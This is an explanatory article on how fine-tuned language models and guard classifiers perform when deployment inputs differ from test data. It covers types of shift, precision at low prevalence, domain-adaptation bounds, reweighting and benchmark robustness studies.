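# How fine-tuned language models perform when deployment inputs differ from test inputs

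## What can change between testing and deployment

Fine-tuning is the further training of an already trained language model on data for a particular task or behaviour. A company might fine-tune a general-purpose model on old support tickets so that it sorts new ones by urgency. It might also fine-tune one on messages that people have labelled safe or unsafe to make a guard model, which is a classifier that screens prompts and responses. Before release, the developer tests the model on examples not used in training. Users then send it inputs on other topics and in other languages, months or years later, and the test results may not hold for those inputs.

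### The held-out test

Each example in supervised fine-tuning pairs an input text x with the output y that the developer wants, such as a label or an example answer. Training adjusts the model's parameters to lower the average loss, which measures how far the model's outputs are from the wanted ones. A model can lower its loss by memorising the examples, so developers keep some of them out of training and score the model on those. Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, calls this split the "one simple trick" that machine learning depends on.

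Held-out testing assumes that deployment data come from the same distribution as the test data. The source distribution, p(x, y), is the population of inputs and right answers from which the training and test examples came. The deployment distribution, q(x, y), is the population the model encounters in use. If q equals p, the score on held-out data (the in-distribution score) is a fair estimate of performance in use, with a known margin of error. For example, a classifier that gets 95% of 2,000 test messages right has a true accuracy within about one percentage point of that. This margin covers only the random variation from sampling the test examples, so if q differs from p, the margin doesn't indicate how far off the estimate is. Michel (2021) writes in *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* that the standard guarantees break down in this case.

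Any difference between p and q counts as a distribution shift. (The literature has plenty of other names for it. Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012), in *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, list "concept drift", "changing environments" and "fracture points" among them, and call the muddle a disservice to the field.)

Held-out data also share any quirks in how the training data were collected. Michel describes a case from natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another or contradicts it. Researchers had paid crowd workers to write contradicting sentences, and the workers often simply added "not" or "never". A model that treats negation as a sign of contradiction fails on pairs in which a negated sentence does follow, but it still scores well on the held-out pairs because the same workers wrote them.

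### Inputs, label frequencies and right answers

The joint distribution of inputs x and labels y factors in two ways. The first, p(x, y) = p(x) p(y | x), multiplies the distribution of inputs by the distribution of correct labels given the input. The second, p(x, y) = p(y) p(x | y), multiplies the label frequencies by the distribution of texts with each label. The standard types of shift come from changing one factor while the other factor in the same product stays fixed.

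In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs changes but the correct answers for a given input do not (q(x) ≠ p(x), while q(y | x) = p(y | x)). This can happen when a toxicity classifier is trained on comments from one social media platform and used on another with the same moderation rules. Covariate shift would not hurt a model that had learned the correct rule for every possible text. But real models learn the rule best for the kinds of text that were common in training, and covariate shift brings in more text of kinds that were rare.

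Label shift, also called prior probability shift, changes how common each label is: q(y) ≠ p(y), while q(x | y) = p(x | y). For example, spam might have been a fifth of all mail when a developer tested a filter and be half of it now, while spam and ordinary mail each read as they did before. Developers often create label shift by testing on balanced classes. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018) note in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* that balanced training classes are common in computer vision, while classes in real tasks are rarely equally common.

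Concept shift changes the right answer for the same input, so q(y | x) ≠ p(y | x) while q(x) = p(x). Michel gives the example of reclaimed slurs, which can be abuse or ordinary speech depending on the speaker, so even human annotators struggle to label a sentence without knowing who wrote it. *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) gives the milder example of sorting articles into local and world news, where the correct label depends on the newspaper's location. Moreno-Torres and colleagues regard concept shift as the hardest of the three to deal with.

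The inputs and the right answers can also change together. When a chat service opens in a new country, for example, the topics, the share of abusive messages and the local sense of what counts as an insult all change. *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (2022) gives this case its own category, full shift. Some researchers consider it rarer than either change alone and currently impossible to solve, though for language it is hard to believe that it is rarer. Distinguishing the two changes is still useful because each calls for a different check. Unlabelled deployment text can reveal that the inputs have changed, but finding out that the right answers have changed takes someone who knows the new answers.

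A natural shift is one that arises without anyone trying to make the model fail. An out-of-distribution input, in the strict sense, is one that is very unlikely under the source distribution or fits none of the labels the model was trained on, such as a Welsh recipe sent to a classifier of English support tickets. An adversarial input is one that somebody chose because it makes the model fail, such as an insult misspelt to get past a filter.

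### From a score to a decision

Most classifiers produce a score and then convert it into a decision. Guard models in the style of Llama Guard, a widely used family from Meta, write "safe" or "unsafe" as the first token (a word or piece of a word) of their output. *TWGuard* (2026), which fine-tunes a guard for a local linguistic context, uses the model's probability for that first token as the score. The operator picks a threshold, and the system flags every message that scores at or above it.

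*BanglaVeilGuard* (2026), a guard for prompts in Bangla, refuses a prompt when its unsafe score reaches 0.43. Prompts with lower scores go to review if the classifier is unsure (its most probable label has a probability of 0.55 or less) and pass otherwise. The developers chose these cut-offs on 348 development examples to balance catching unsafe prompts against raising false alarms. They keep a second setting of 0.35 for operators who would rather catch more. Lowering a threshold catches at least as many harmful prompts, but it also flags at least as many harmless ones.

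Several rates describe the result:

- The false-negative rate is the share of harmful messages that the classifier misses. Recall is the rest, the share it catches.
- The false-positive rate is the share of harmless messages that it flags.
- Precision is the share of flagged messages that really are harmful.
- F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2PR / (P + R), which is low whenever either of them is low.

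A safety classifier that flags only a small subset of unsafe content can still have very high precision, so *TRACE* (2026), a safety benchmark for reasoning models, says precision must be interpreted together with recall.

The false-negative rate is calculated only from harmful messages, and the false-positive rate only from harmless ones. Precision is calculated from both, so it depends on the relative sizes of the two groups. F1 does too, because it is calculated partly from precision.

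### The same classifier where harm is rare

The proportion of harmful messages can change between testing and deployment, and this affects how many of a classifier's flags are correct. For example, a classifier might catch 90% of harmful messages and flag 1% of harmless ones. In a test set of 100,000 messages, 10% of them harmful, it would flag 9,000 harmful messages and 900 harmless ones. If those rates stayed the same in a service where 0.1% of messages are harmful, it would flag 90 harmful messages and 999 harmless ones out of every 100,000.

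| | 10% harmful | 0.1% harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful messages | 10,000 | 100 |
| Harmful messages caught | 9,000 | 90 |
| Harmless messages flagged | 900 | 999 |
| Precision | 91% | 8% |
| F1 | 0.90 | 0.15 |
| Accuracy | 98.1% | 99.0% |

Precision falls from about 91% to about 8%, though nobody has touched the model. A moderator who used to find one false alarm in eleven flags now finds about eleven in twelve. Accuracy, meanwhile, goes up, because harmless messages are easy and there are more of them. (A classifier that never flagged anything would reach 99.9% on this service.)

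With a share π of harmful messages, recall r and false-positive rate f, precision is πr / (πr + (1 − π)f). Only π has changed in the example. Lipton and colleagues prove that a fixed classifier's error rates within each label stay the same under label shift. Formally, q(ŷ | y) = p(ŷ | y), where ŷ is the classifier's output. This holds because the output depends on the true label only through the text, and the distribution of texts within each label has not changed.

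Imbalances this large do occur in practice. OpenAI estimates in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) that 0.05% of messages contain indicators of suicidal ideation or intent, and that 0.01% show possible signs of psychosis or mania. At 0.05%, about 4% of the flags from the classifier in the table would be correct. OpenAI compares the problem to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. It accepts some false positives in order to get useful recall.

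The operator can compensate to some extent by raising the threshold. For half the flags to be correct at 0.1% prevalence with recall still at 90%, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.09%, an eleventh of what it was. A higher threshold can reduce it that far, but normally lowers recall somewhat.

The example is also optimistic because it assumes pure label shift, which requires harmful messages in deployment to resemble those in the test. Test builders often look for unusual harmful messages. OpenAI, for example, selects offline test conversations that are highly likely to draw a bad response, and warns that the resulting error rates do not represent average traffic. If the harmful messages in deployment differ from those in the test, the 90% figure may not hold either.

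### Where deployment inputs come to differ

Natural shifts in language data mostly run along six lines: topic and source, time, user group, region, conversation length, and language.

The most familiar changes are in topic and source. For example, a translation system trained on news articles may be used to translate social media comments, which contain slang, typos and missing words. Inputs also change over time, as words take on new meanings and new subjects appear. Language varies by region too, and Michel cites an automatic translation that turned "good morning" into "attack them" because of a difference in dialect.

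Seegmiller and Preum (2026), in *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, measured three of these lines in WildChat, a collection of about a million real queries from people who got free access to OpenAI's models in return for their data. They kept the English prompts and sorted them in three ways: into twelve successive periods between April 2023 and May 2024, into user groups by how early and how heavily people used the service, and into nine places such as California, Paris and Tokyo. To compare the piles they used MAUVE, a measure of the overlap between two bodies of text on which values near 0 mean a large difference. Prompts from different periods scored 0.54 on average and prompts from different places 0.05. So place made far more difference than a few months did, even with language held constant. These are figures for one free service, with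 IP addresses standing in for users, and another service could easily look different. (The two authors label all of their shifted settings "out-of-distribution", a much looser use of the term than the strict one.)

Conversation length is easy to overlook because a test made of single messages contains no long conversations. OpenAI therefore built a separate test set of long, difficult conversations, and estimates that its models stayed over 95% reliable on them. Language can also change between testing and deployment, between users, or partway through a conversation.

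A deployment may bring in groups that were missing from the training data, or it may only change the proportions of familiar ones. *WILDS* (2020), a benchmark of realistic shifts, calls the first case domain generalization and the second subpopulation shift. A change in proportions alone can change a model's average accuracy. Suppose a classifier is right on 95% of English messages and 75% of Thai ones. It scores 93% overall when there are nine English messages for every Thai one, but 85% when there are equal numbers, even though its accuracy in each language is the same. A developer who had reported accuracy separately for each language could have predicted this drop.

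### Losing capability and losing reliability

A model can lose capability when its inputs shift, meaning it can no longer do the task. For example, it may be unable to parse a dialect, or may no longer rank harmful messages above harmless ones. It can also keep the skill but become less reliable. Its stated confidence may stop matching how often it is right (a loss of calibration), its answers to the same request may vary from one run to the next, or its error rates at a fixed threshold may drift. An average score can miss these losses of reliability.

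In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) formally distinguish reliability from capability in AI agents, systems that carry out tasks by taking actions. To measure outcome consistency, one of their twelve metrics, they run each task several times and compute (2s − 1)², where s is the success rate. An agent that always solves half of its tasks and always fails the other half scores 1, while one that solves every task half the time scores 0. Both have an accuracy of 50%, but only the first lets a user learn which tasks to hand over. Across 15 models and two benchmarks, Rabanser and colleagues found that recent gains in capability had brought only small improvements in reliability. They tested rephrased instructions, tool faults and reordered data on a fixed set of tasks rather than a new population of users, so their result supports treating capability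 and reliability as separate properties but doesn't show how either holds up when inputs shift naturally.

Label shift can ruin a model's calibration without changing how well it ranks messages. Suppose a guard model gives an ambiguous message a score of 0.5, and its scores are well calibrated when 10% of messages are harmful, so half of the messages like this one are harmful. The prior odds of harm are 1 to 9, so even odds after reading the text mean that such text is nine times as common among harmful messages as among harmless ones. If the share of harmful messages then falls to 0.1%, the prior odds become 1 to 999. The ratio of nine still holds, so the odds after reading the text are 9 to 999, a probability of about 0.9%. The model still gives the message a score of 0.5, and it ranks messages as well as it did before.

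## Theory: what a score on one distribution implies about another

A developer who knows a classifier's error on the source distribution p can use it in two ways to learn about the error on the deployment distribution q. One is to calculate an upper limit on the deployment error, based on a distance between p and q. The other is to recalculate the test score for a different mix of inputs. Both depend on assumptions that the test data can't confirm.

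### A bound on deployment error

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved the standard bound for classifiers with two labels. Let H be the set of classifiers that training could return. Then every classifier h in H satisfies

ε_q(h) ≤ ε_p(h) + ½ d(p, q) + λ

The term ε_p(h) is the source error, which a held-out test estimates, and ε_q(h) is the deployment error.

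Two classifiers from H may disagree at different rates on source inputs and deployment inputs. Half the divergence d(p, q) is the largest gap between those two rates over all pairs in H. So if two classifiers agree on every source message but disagree on 30% of deployment messages, ½d is at least 0.30. Because d depends only on the inputs, a developer can estimate it from unlabelled text.

The last term, λ, is the lowest total error, ε_p + ε_q, that any single classifier in H achieves. It is large when the right answers change between p and q. If the inputs stay the same but the right answer flips for 10% of them, any output on one of those inputs is wrong under either p or q, so λ is at least 0.10.

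The proof compares h with h\*, the classifier that achieves λ:

1. Where h is wrong on a deployment input, either h\* is wrong too or the two disagree. So ε_q(h) is at most ε_q(h\*) plus the rate at which h and h\* disagree under q.
2. By the definition of d, that rate is at most ½d higher than the rate at which they disagree under p.
3. Where h and h\* disagree on a source input, one of them must be wrong. So their disagreement rate under p is at most ε_p(h) + ε_p(h\*).

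Adding these up gives ε_p(h) + ½d + ε_p(h\*) + ε_q(h\*), and the last two terms are λ.

### Why the bound is usually too loose to use

Suppose a classifier has a source error of 0.05, half the divergence is 0.30 and λ is 0.05. The bound is then 0.05 + 0.30 + 0.05 = 0.40, so the classifier will be wrong on at most 40% of deployment inputs, compared with 50% for a coin toss. Swapping p and q in the proof also gives a lower limit, but here it is below zero, so the true error could be anything from 0 to 40%.

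Much of the slack comes from using the largest gap over all pairs of classifiers in H, when the proof only requires the gap for h and h\*. A large neural network can represent so many classifiers that limiting the pairs to H excludes very little. For example, a guard model might be tested in English and used in Hindi. A network can tell the two scripts apart, so H contains pairs of classifiers that agree on all English messages and disagree on all Hindi ones. Half the divergence is then 1, and the bound on the guard's Hindi error exceeds 100% even if it works perfectly in Hindi.

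The developer can't calculate λ without labelled deployment data either. Ben-David and colleagues concede that anyone with enough target labels to estimate λ wouldn't need to adapt a source classifier.

Estimating d from a finite sample also loosens the bound. With m unlabelled inputs from each distribution, it adds the term 4√((2D ln 2m + ln(2/δ)) / m), where D is the VC dimension (a measure of how rich H is) and δ is the accepted chance that the bound fails. Ben-David and colleagues illustrated their theory on Amazon reviews, using linear classifiers with a VC dimension of 1,601 and between 5,000 and 6,000 unlabelled reviews per product type. With m = 5,000 and δ = 0.05, the extra term is about 9.7, well above the maximum possible error rate of 1. Reducing it to 0.05 would take about 420 million reviews from each product type.

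They left this term out of their plots and warned against reading the plotted bounds as estimates of the error. With book or DVD reviews as the source, the distance alone was well above ½. More distant product types did give higher error on the target, which was clothing reviews. So a measured divergence can be used to warn of higher error, but not to predict its size.

Breitholtz and Johansson (2023), in *Practicality of generalization guarantees for unsupervised domain adaptation with neural networks*, tested existing bounds on image classification tasks and found all of them vacuous, meaning too loose to rule out anything useful. Finite-sample terms caused much of the looseness. Combining the bounds with a newer, data-dependent analysis improved them greatly.

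Another response is to shrink the divergence by training the model to discard information about which distribution an input came from. Zhao (2026) points out in *From Approximation to Emergence* that this can raise λ. For instance, a word may be an insult in one language and harmless in another, and a classifier that can't tell the languages apart can't label it correctly in both.

### Reweighting the test set

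Importance weighting gives an estimate instead of an upper limit. Write ℓ(x, y) for the loss on an example, which is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise. The deployment error is the average loss under q, and multiplying and dividing by p turns it into an average under p:

E_q[ℓ] = Σ q(x, y) ℓ(x, y) = Σ p(x, y) · (q(x, y) / p(x, y)) · ℓ(x, y) = E_p[w ℓ], with w = q(x, y) / p(x, y)

A developer can estimate a model's deployment score from the labelled test set by weighting each example by w, its probability in deployment (q) divided by its probability in the test (p). Under covariate shift, the probability of each answer given the input is the same in both, so it cancels and w = q(x) / p(x), which can be estimated from unlabelled text. Under label shift, w = q(y) / p(y). If only the proportions of some groups have changed, w is a group's share in deployment divided by its share in the test.

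Take a classifier with an error of 4% in English and 20% in Hindi:

| | Error | Share of test | Share of deployment | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 4% | 90% | 50% | 0.56 |
| Hindi | 20% | 10% | 50% | 5 |

On the test, the error is 0.9 × 4% + 0.1 × 20% = 5.6%. In deployment it is 0.5 × 4% + 0.5 × 20% = 12%, more than twice as high.

The new estimate is noisier, however. If the test had 2,000 messages, the 200 Hindi ones now account for half of the result, and the margin of error grows from about 1 percentage point to about 2.8. A common rule of thumb is to divide the size of the test by the average squared weight, which is 0.9 × 0.56² + 0.1 × 5² ≈ 2.8. By that rule, the 2,000 messages give an estimate about as precise as 720 messages drawn from the deployment mix would.

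### Where reweighting fails

If the test contains no Hindi, p is zero for every Hindi message and the weight q / p is undefined. English contributes 2 points to the deployment error and Hindi could contribute anything from 0 to 50, so the total is between 2% and 52%. A script that skips the missing language without warning would report 4%. Five Hindi messages among 2,000 would hardly be better, because each would get a weight of 200 and together they would determine half of the estimate.

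More English data wouldn't help, and Zhao gives a short proof of the general point. Two worlds can have identical source data but opposite right answers on inputs absent from the source. A method that learns only from the source must return the same classifier in both worlds, and that classifier is wrong on each of those inputs in one world or the other. So no such method can guarantee a low error in both. A multilingual model may well work in Hindi because it was trained on Hindi text before fine-tuning, but its English score isn't evidence that it will.

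Reweighting by the text alone also fails when the relation between text and label changes. Suppose the operator adopts a new policy that reverses the labels of 10% of Hindi messages. The classifier was right on 80% of those messages, so it is now wrong on 80% of them. Its Hindi error becomes 0.9 × 20% + 0.1 × 80% = 26%, and its overall error 15%. The reweighted estimate is still 12%, because the weights depend only on the texts, which haven't changed. Mohri, in *Advanced Machine Learning*, says this kind of correction requires both that the source cover every kind of deployment input and that the labelling function be the same.

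### Benchmarks with a different mix of prompts

A benchmark average usually gives every prompt the same weight, which assumes that the benchmark has the same mix of prompts as deployment. *Examining the robustness of LLM evaluation to the distributional assumptions of benchmarks* (Ailem, Marazopoulou and colleagues, 2024) tested how much this assumption matters. They scored between 8 and 14 language models on each of four benchmarks: ANLI (logical inference), HellaSwag (picking the likely continuation of an event), CommonsenseQA, and CNN/Daily Mail (news summaries).

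One study first grouped prompts on which the models tended to succeed and fail together, then changed the weights within those groups. Some models moved five places in the ranking. The study also drew 100,000 sets of random weights. A model's score could change by up to 10% on the first three benchmarks and up to 3% on the summaries. The top two models swapped places in about half of the draws on ANLI, but effectively never on CNN/Daily Mail.

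The random weights are weaker evidence than they appear, because spreading weight at random over about 1,200 prompts is much like drawing a new test set of the same size. For a model with 70% accuracy, this gives the score a standard deviation of about 1.3 points, and the most extreme of 100,000 draws would land nearly 6 points from the average. Sampling noise could therefore account for most of the 10% range, and two models that swap places half the time may be equally accurate.

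*Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) uses mixes closer to real ones. It labels questions from 54 benchmarks by subject, then repeatedly draws 1,000-question tests in four ways: at random, with subjects balanced, and with the subject mix of each of two existing evaluations, MixEval and Chatbot Arena. About a quarter of the Chatbot Arena questions are on the humanities and social sciences, compared with more than half in MixEval. Across the four, the accuracy of 15 open-weight models varied by 3.39 percentage points on average in English and 4.95 in Korean, and one model's varied by 7.25. The top-ranked model can also change. For an imagined English legal chatbot, Qwen3-30B ranked first on a test matched to the job, while the larger Qwen3-Next-80B ranked first on a general test.

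The mix of subjects can also distort comparisons between languages. In KMMLU, a Korean counterpart of the exam benchmark MMLU, 76.1% of the questions are on science, technology, engineering or mathematics, whereas more than half of the English MMLU is on the humanities and social sciences. A model may therefore score lower on KMMLU than on MMLU because it is worse at Korean or because it is worse at technical subjects.

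### Changes that the text doesn't reveal

Weights can correct only for the differences used to compute them. In the Hindi example they depend on language alone, so the 12% is right only if Hindi messages in deployment resemble Hindi messages in the test. *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift* (Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael, 2026) studies what happens when the weights leave out something relevant. It divides a shift into an observed part, which a model's numerical representation of the text captures, and an unobserved part, which it does not. The unobserved part consists of facts outside the text, such as who wrote a reclaimed slur, and details that a human reader would notice but the representation loses.

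They start from a "doubly robust" estimate, which combines importance weights w with a second model g that predicts the loss on each input:

E_p[w(ℓ − g)] + E_q[g]

This averages the predicted loss over unlabelled deployment texts, then corrects it with the prediction errors on labelled source texts. It comes out right if either the weights or the predictions are right, but an omitted variable can spoil both. So they add a worst-case allowance of ρ C_Y C_D σ ν to the estimate, where

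- σ is the typical error in predicting the loss from the observed text;
- ν is the square root of the average squared weight, which grows as p and q overlap less;
- C_Y measures how much of the unexplained variation in the loss the omitted variables would explain;
- C_D measures how much they would add to the variation in the weights;
- ρ measures how closely those two effects go together.

An omitted variable therefore biases the estimate only if it is linked to both the loss and the difference between source and deployment. The developer can calculate σ and ν from the data but has to assume values for ρ, C_Y and C_D, for example by hiding a known feature and measuring the effect. In the English and Hindi example, σ is about 0.22 and ν about 1.67. The worst case rises from 12% to about 16% if the product ρ C_Y C_D is 0.1, and to about 23% if it is 0.3.

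Lin and colleagues tried this with GPT-4.1 on MATH, a set of competition problems, and on two altered versions of it. One version keeps the reasoning and changes surface details such as the numbers, and the other changes the reasoning. The doubly robust estimate was too optimistic on both, and more so where the reasoning had changed. With most of the simpler text models they used to calculate weights, the original problems and the ones with changed reasoning appeared to overlap almost perfectly, so the weights showed hardly any shift even though the estimate was furthest off there.

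With a large enough allowance, the worst case matched GPT-4.1's true performance. But the allowance has no upper limit, so the worst case can be made to match any shortfall, and finding the right size required labels from the altered problems. Without such labels, the method shows how strong an omitted variable would have to be to overturn a conclusion.

They also trained small models to minimise the worst case. This improved results on a shift from Reddit to Gab in hate-speech detection and on a shift in the emotion that writers had intended, but assuming too strong an omitted variable made the models worse. These were linear models built on word-category features, so it is unclear how much a fine-tuned language model would gain.

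### Equal scores, different models

Reweighting concerns one model whose errors the developer has measured, but the same training pipeline may be able to return many models with equally strong held-out performance. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour and colleagues (2020) call such a pipeline underspecified. Developers often treat these models as interchangeable, though they may behave differently on other distributions.

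Suppose a company fine-tunes a classifier to find urgent support tickets. In its source data, the presence of the phrase "production server" matches the urgent label 95% of the time. One model could rely on that phrase and another on the problem described. If both score 95% on held-out source data, the company can't tell from the score which kind of model it has. The company then opens the service to home users, among whom the phrase matches the label only half the time. The model that relies on the phrase now scores 50%, while the other still scores 95% if it works as well as before.

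This also partly explains why the domain-adaptation bound is loose. If the two models make their errors independently, they disagree on about 10% of source tickets and 50% of deployment tickets, so half the divergence is at least 0.40. But λ is at most 0.10, because the model that relies on the problem described works on both source and deployment tickets. With a source error of 0.05, the bound is at least 0.45 plus λ. It has to be that high because it applies to every classifier in H, including the one that relies on the phrase.

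Collecting more source tickets would not help much, since both models would still score 95%. D'Amour and colleagues recommend stress tests, which use inputs chosen to show whether a model behaves as deployment requires. Here, those inputs would be urgent tickets without the phrase and trivial tickets with it.

The argument shows that models with equal scores can differ, but experiments are needed to measure by how much. D'Amour and colleagues give examples from computer vision, medical imaging, language processing, clinical risk prediction and genomics. Even two training runs that differ only in their random seed can produce different models.

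### What would license a transfer claim

To move from 5.6% on the test to 12% in deployment, a developer has to assume four things:

- **Coverage.** Every kind of input that matters in deployment appears in the test, often enough to measure the error on it.
- **Stable errors within each group.** Hindi messages in deployment are as hard as Hindi messages in the test, and the same answers are right.
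- **A known mix.** The developer knows what share of deployment traffic each group makes up.
- **The same model.** The deployed model is the one that took the test, not a retrained version with a similar average.

Unlabelled traffic is enough to check the coverage and the mix, but not the errors within each group.

Without coverage, the developer needs a stronger assumption about what stays the same. One option is to assume that the correct rule holds everywhere while misleading cues vary. Zhao notes that using this assumption requires training data from several settings in which the cues do vary. If the production-server phrase predicts urgency equally well in all of them, the data contain no evidence that it is unreliable. Another option is to rely on an empirical regularity, such as the tendency of models with higher source accuracy to also have higher accuracy on shifted data. This is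 reliable only to the extent that the new case resembles the old ones.

Zhao also describes testable learning, in which the learner receives labelled source data and unlabelled deployment data and must either return a classifier with low error or reject the deployment sample. This lets the developer check a condition rather than rely on an untested assumption about the shift.

Labelling some deployment data avoids most of the difficulty of inferring deployment error from a test score. If the current error rate is about 12%, a random sample of 400 labelled deployment messages is enough to estimate it to within about 3 percentage points, without any assumption about how the test and deployment distributions are related.

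## Benchmark experiments: how fine-tuned models score on new data for the same task

Labelling deployment data is costly, so researchers mostly study shift with datasets that somebody has already labelled. They fine-tune a model on one dataset, score it on held-out examples from that dataset, and then score it on other datasets for the same task. A sentiment classifier might train on film reviews, for instance, and then take tests on reviews of restaurants and phones. It gets no training examples from the new datasets, and the set of labels stays the same. (Researchers usually call the new datasets "out-of-distribution", in the loose sense.)

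### Large drops on some tasks, hardly any on others

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *GLUE-X*, fine-tuned 19 models, including versions of BERT, RoBERTa, T5 and GPT-2, on eight tasks from GLUE, a standard collection of English language-understanding tests. They then tested the models on 15 other datasets for the same tasks. The average score fell by about 17 points, from about 84 to about 67. The paper reports this as a 20.05% drop, measured as a share of the original score.

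The average hides large differences between tasks. These are the scores of ELECTRA-large, the best of the fine-tuned models, next to those of people who labelled samples of the same shifted data:

| Task | Source score | Shifted score | Drop in points | Human shifted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (sentiment) | 97.3 | 94.7 | 2.6 | 92.4 |
| STS-B (sentence similarity) | 88.1 | 81.1 | 6.9 | 80.3 |
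| RTE (entailment) | 88.5 | 78.7 | 9.7 | 86.5 |
| MNLI (entailment or contradiction) | 89.3 | 76.9 | 12.4 | 84.1 |
| QQP (duplicate questions) | 89.8 | 77.2 | 12.6 | 78.5 |
| QNLI (does a passage answer a question?) | 93.7 | 80.4 | 13.2 | 81.1 |
| MRPC (paraphrase) | 92.6 | 70.0 | 22.6 | 79.3 |
| CoLA (is a sentence acceptable English?) | 74.3 | 37.9 | 36.5 | 59.0 |

The model's sentiment analysis score hardly fell, even though SST-2 consists of film reviews and the shifted data include product reviews from Amazon and Flipkart. But its CoLA score halved. CoLA scores are correlations, so guessing gives about 0. Without CoLA, the model's average drop would be 11.4 points instead of 14.6.

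People did worse on the shifted data too. Their average fell from 87.1 to 80.1, although they had seen only instructions and a few source examples and so had little chance to pick up the quirks of the source. (The human scores for RTE, MRPC and QQP were provisional.)

In *Whispers of Doubt Amidst Echoes of Triumph in NLP Robustness*, Gupta, Rajendhran and colleagues (2023) examined which of the field's usual tests are still difficult for models. They reviewed 177 conference papers from 2020 to 2022 and collected 101 pairings of a training dataset with a shifted or deliberately difficult test set. They fine-tuned 19 models, with between 60 million and 13 billion parameters, on the 13 training datasets. On 14 of the pairings, at least one model scored over 90% on the source data and lost no more than 3% on the paired test set, and in most of these cases a small model met both thresholds.

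Models still failed on other tasks, including almost all the pairings for claim verification and paraphrase identification. No reading-comprehension model that scored above 90 F1 on its source data did similarly well on shifted data. On NewsQA, which has questions about CNN articles, the best score from a model with at least 85 F1 on its source data was 66.6, about 25 points below that model's source score.

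The 14% figure doesn't measure how many shifts are harmless. A pairing qualified if any one of 19 models succeeded, and a developer without labelled deployment data wouldn't know which model to pick. On the other hand, a pairing on which no model reached 90% on the source could not qualify even if scores did not drop on the new data. The 101 pairings are also ones that researchers liked to use, not a sample of the shifts that deployed models face.

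### What a drop consists of

Two datasets for the same task can differ in difficulty or labeling rules as well as in their inputs.

The original and shifted CoLA datasets seem to label sentences by different rules. Yang and colleagues made the shifted dataset by filling in the options of multiple-choice questions from high-school English exams. Sentences with the right answer count as acceptable and sentences with a wrong answer as unacceptable. One of their unacceptable examples is "Is there a post office near here? Yes, there isn't". The reply contradicts itself, but a model that had learned to judge single sentences might well accept both halves. Exam questions also test vocabulary and meaning, so some wrong answers may produce grammatical sentences. Part of the 36-point drop may therefore be concept shift, which is consistent with the low human score.

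Paraphrase detection has a similar problem. MRPC contains pairs of news sentences, and QQP contains pairs of Quora questions. GLUE-X tests models fine-tuned on either dataset on the other. But Quora might treat two questions as duplicates even if MRPC's annotators would not call them paraphrases.

Researchers can find out how much of a drop in score is due to harder data by training a second model on the shifted dataset. Suppose a classifier scores 90% on its source dataset and 70% on a shifted one. If a second classifier trained on the shifted dataset scores only 74% there, most of the 20-point gap comes from harder data, and the first classifier transferred rather well. If the second classifier scores 90%, the data are learnable and the first classifier failed to transfer. It may have failed because the shifted dataset uses a different labelling rule, which the second classifier learned.

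The choice of datasets matters as much. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Out-of-distribution Robustness in NLP*, introduced BOSS, a benchmark with five tasks, each with one source dataset and three shifted ones. They wanted a test that would stay difficult, so they gave preference to datasets on which scores dropped most. For sentiment they fine-tuned T5-large on Amazon product reviews, where it scored 90.9%, and tried it on six candidates:

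| Candidate | Accuracy | Similarity to Amazon | In BOSS? |
|---|---|---|---|
| DSC (product reviews) | 95.6% | 86 | no |
| IMDb (film reviews) | 92.7% | 37 | no |
| Yelp (business reviews) | 89.3% | 49 | no |
| SST (sentences from film reviews) | 75.2% | 34 | yes |
| SemEval (tweets) | 49.9% | 25 | yes |
| DynaSent (difficult sentences) | 47.4% | 57 | yes |

The model averages 57.5% on the three selected datasets and 75.0% on all six, so its score drops by 33 points or 16 depending on which datasets are included. Neither figure is the true loss. DSC and IMDb are easier because they contain no neutral reviews, while DynaSent includes sentences that people wrote to fool models.

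The similarity scores, which go up to 100, compare the average meaning of the texts as a language model represents it. Like the divergence in the domain-adaptation bound, they poorly predict how much accuracy falls. DynaSent is more similar to the Amazon reviews than IMDb is, yet accuracy on DynaSent is 45 points lower than on IMDb.

### The accuracy line and effective robustness

How much accuracy drops depends on the pair of datasets. For a given pair, models often rank in much the same order on both datasets, and their scores on the shifted data can be predicted from their scores on the source data. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) plotted accuracy on the source data against accuracy on the shifted data for many image models, on tasks such as recognising objects, satellite scenes and wildlife, and the points fell close to a line. Changing the architecture,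 the training settings, the amount of data or the length of training mostly moved a model along the line rather than off it. The relation was more precise than domain-adaptation theory would suggest, but it was weaker for some artificial image corruptions and for classifying tissue samples from different hospitals.

The line is straight only after a transformation, because accuracy can't go above 100%. With p for the source and q for the shifted data, the relation is

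Φ⁻¹(acc_q) ≈ a · Φ⁻¹(acc_p) + b

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative function. Some researchers use the logit instead, which is the logarithm of the odds of being right. The slope a and the intercept b belong to one pair of datasets, and fitting them takes labelled data from both. (*Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) offers a way to estimate them from how often models agree on unlabelled data.)

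Effective robustness measures how far a model lies above the line:

effective robustness of f = acc_q(f) − β(acc_p(f))

Here β(acc_p) is the shifted accuracy that the line predicts from the source accuracy. Suppose that, for ordinary fine-tuned models, the odds of being right on the shifted data are a third of the odds on the source data. A model with 90% source accuracy has odds of 9 to 1. The line predicts odds of 3 to 1 on the shifted data, or 75%. Three models might then compare as follows:

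| | Source accuracy | Predicted shifted accuracy | Actual shifted accuracy | Effective robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90% | 75% | 75% | 0 |
| Model B | 80% | 57% | 65% | +8 |
| Model C | 95% | 86% | 83% | −3 |

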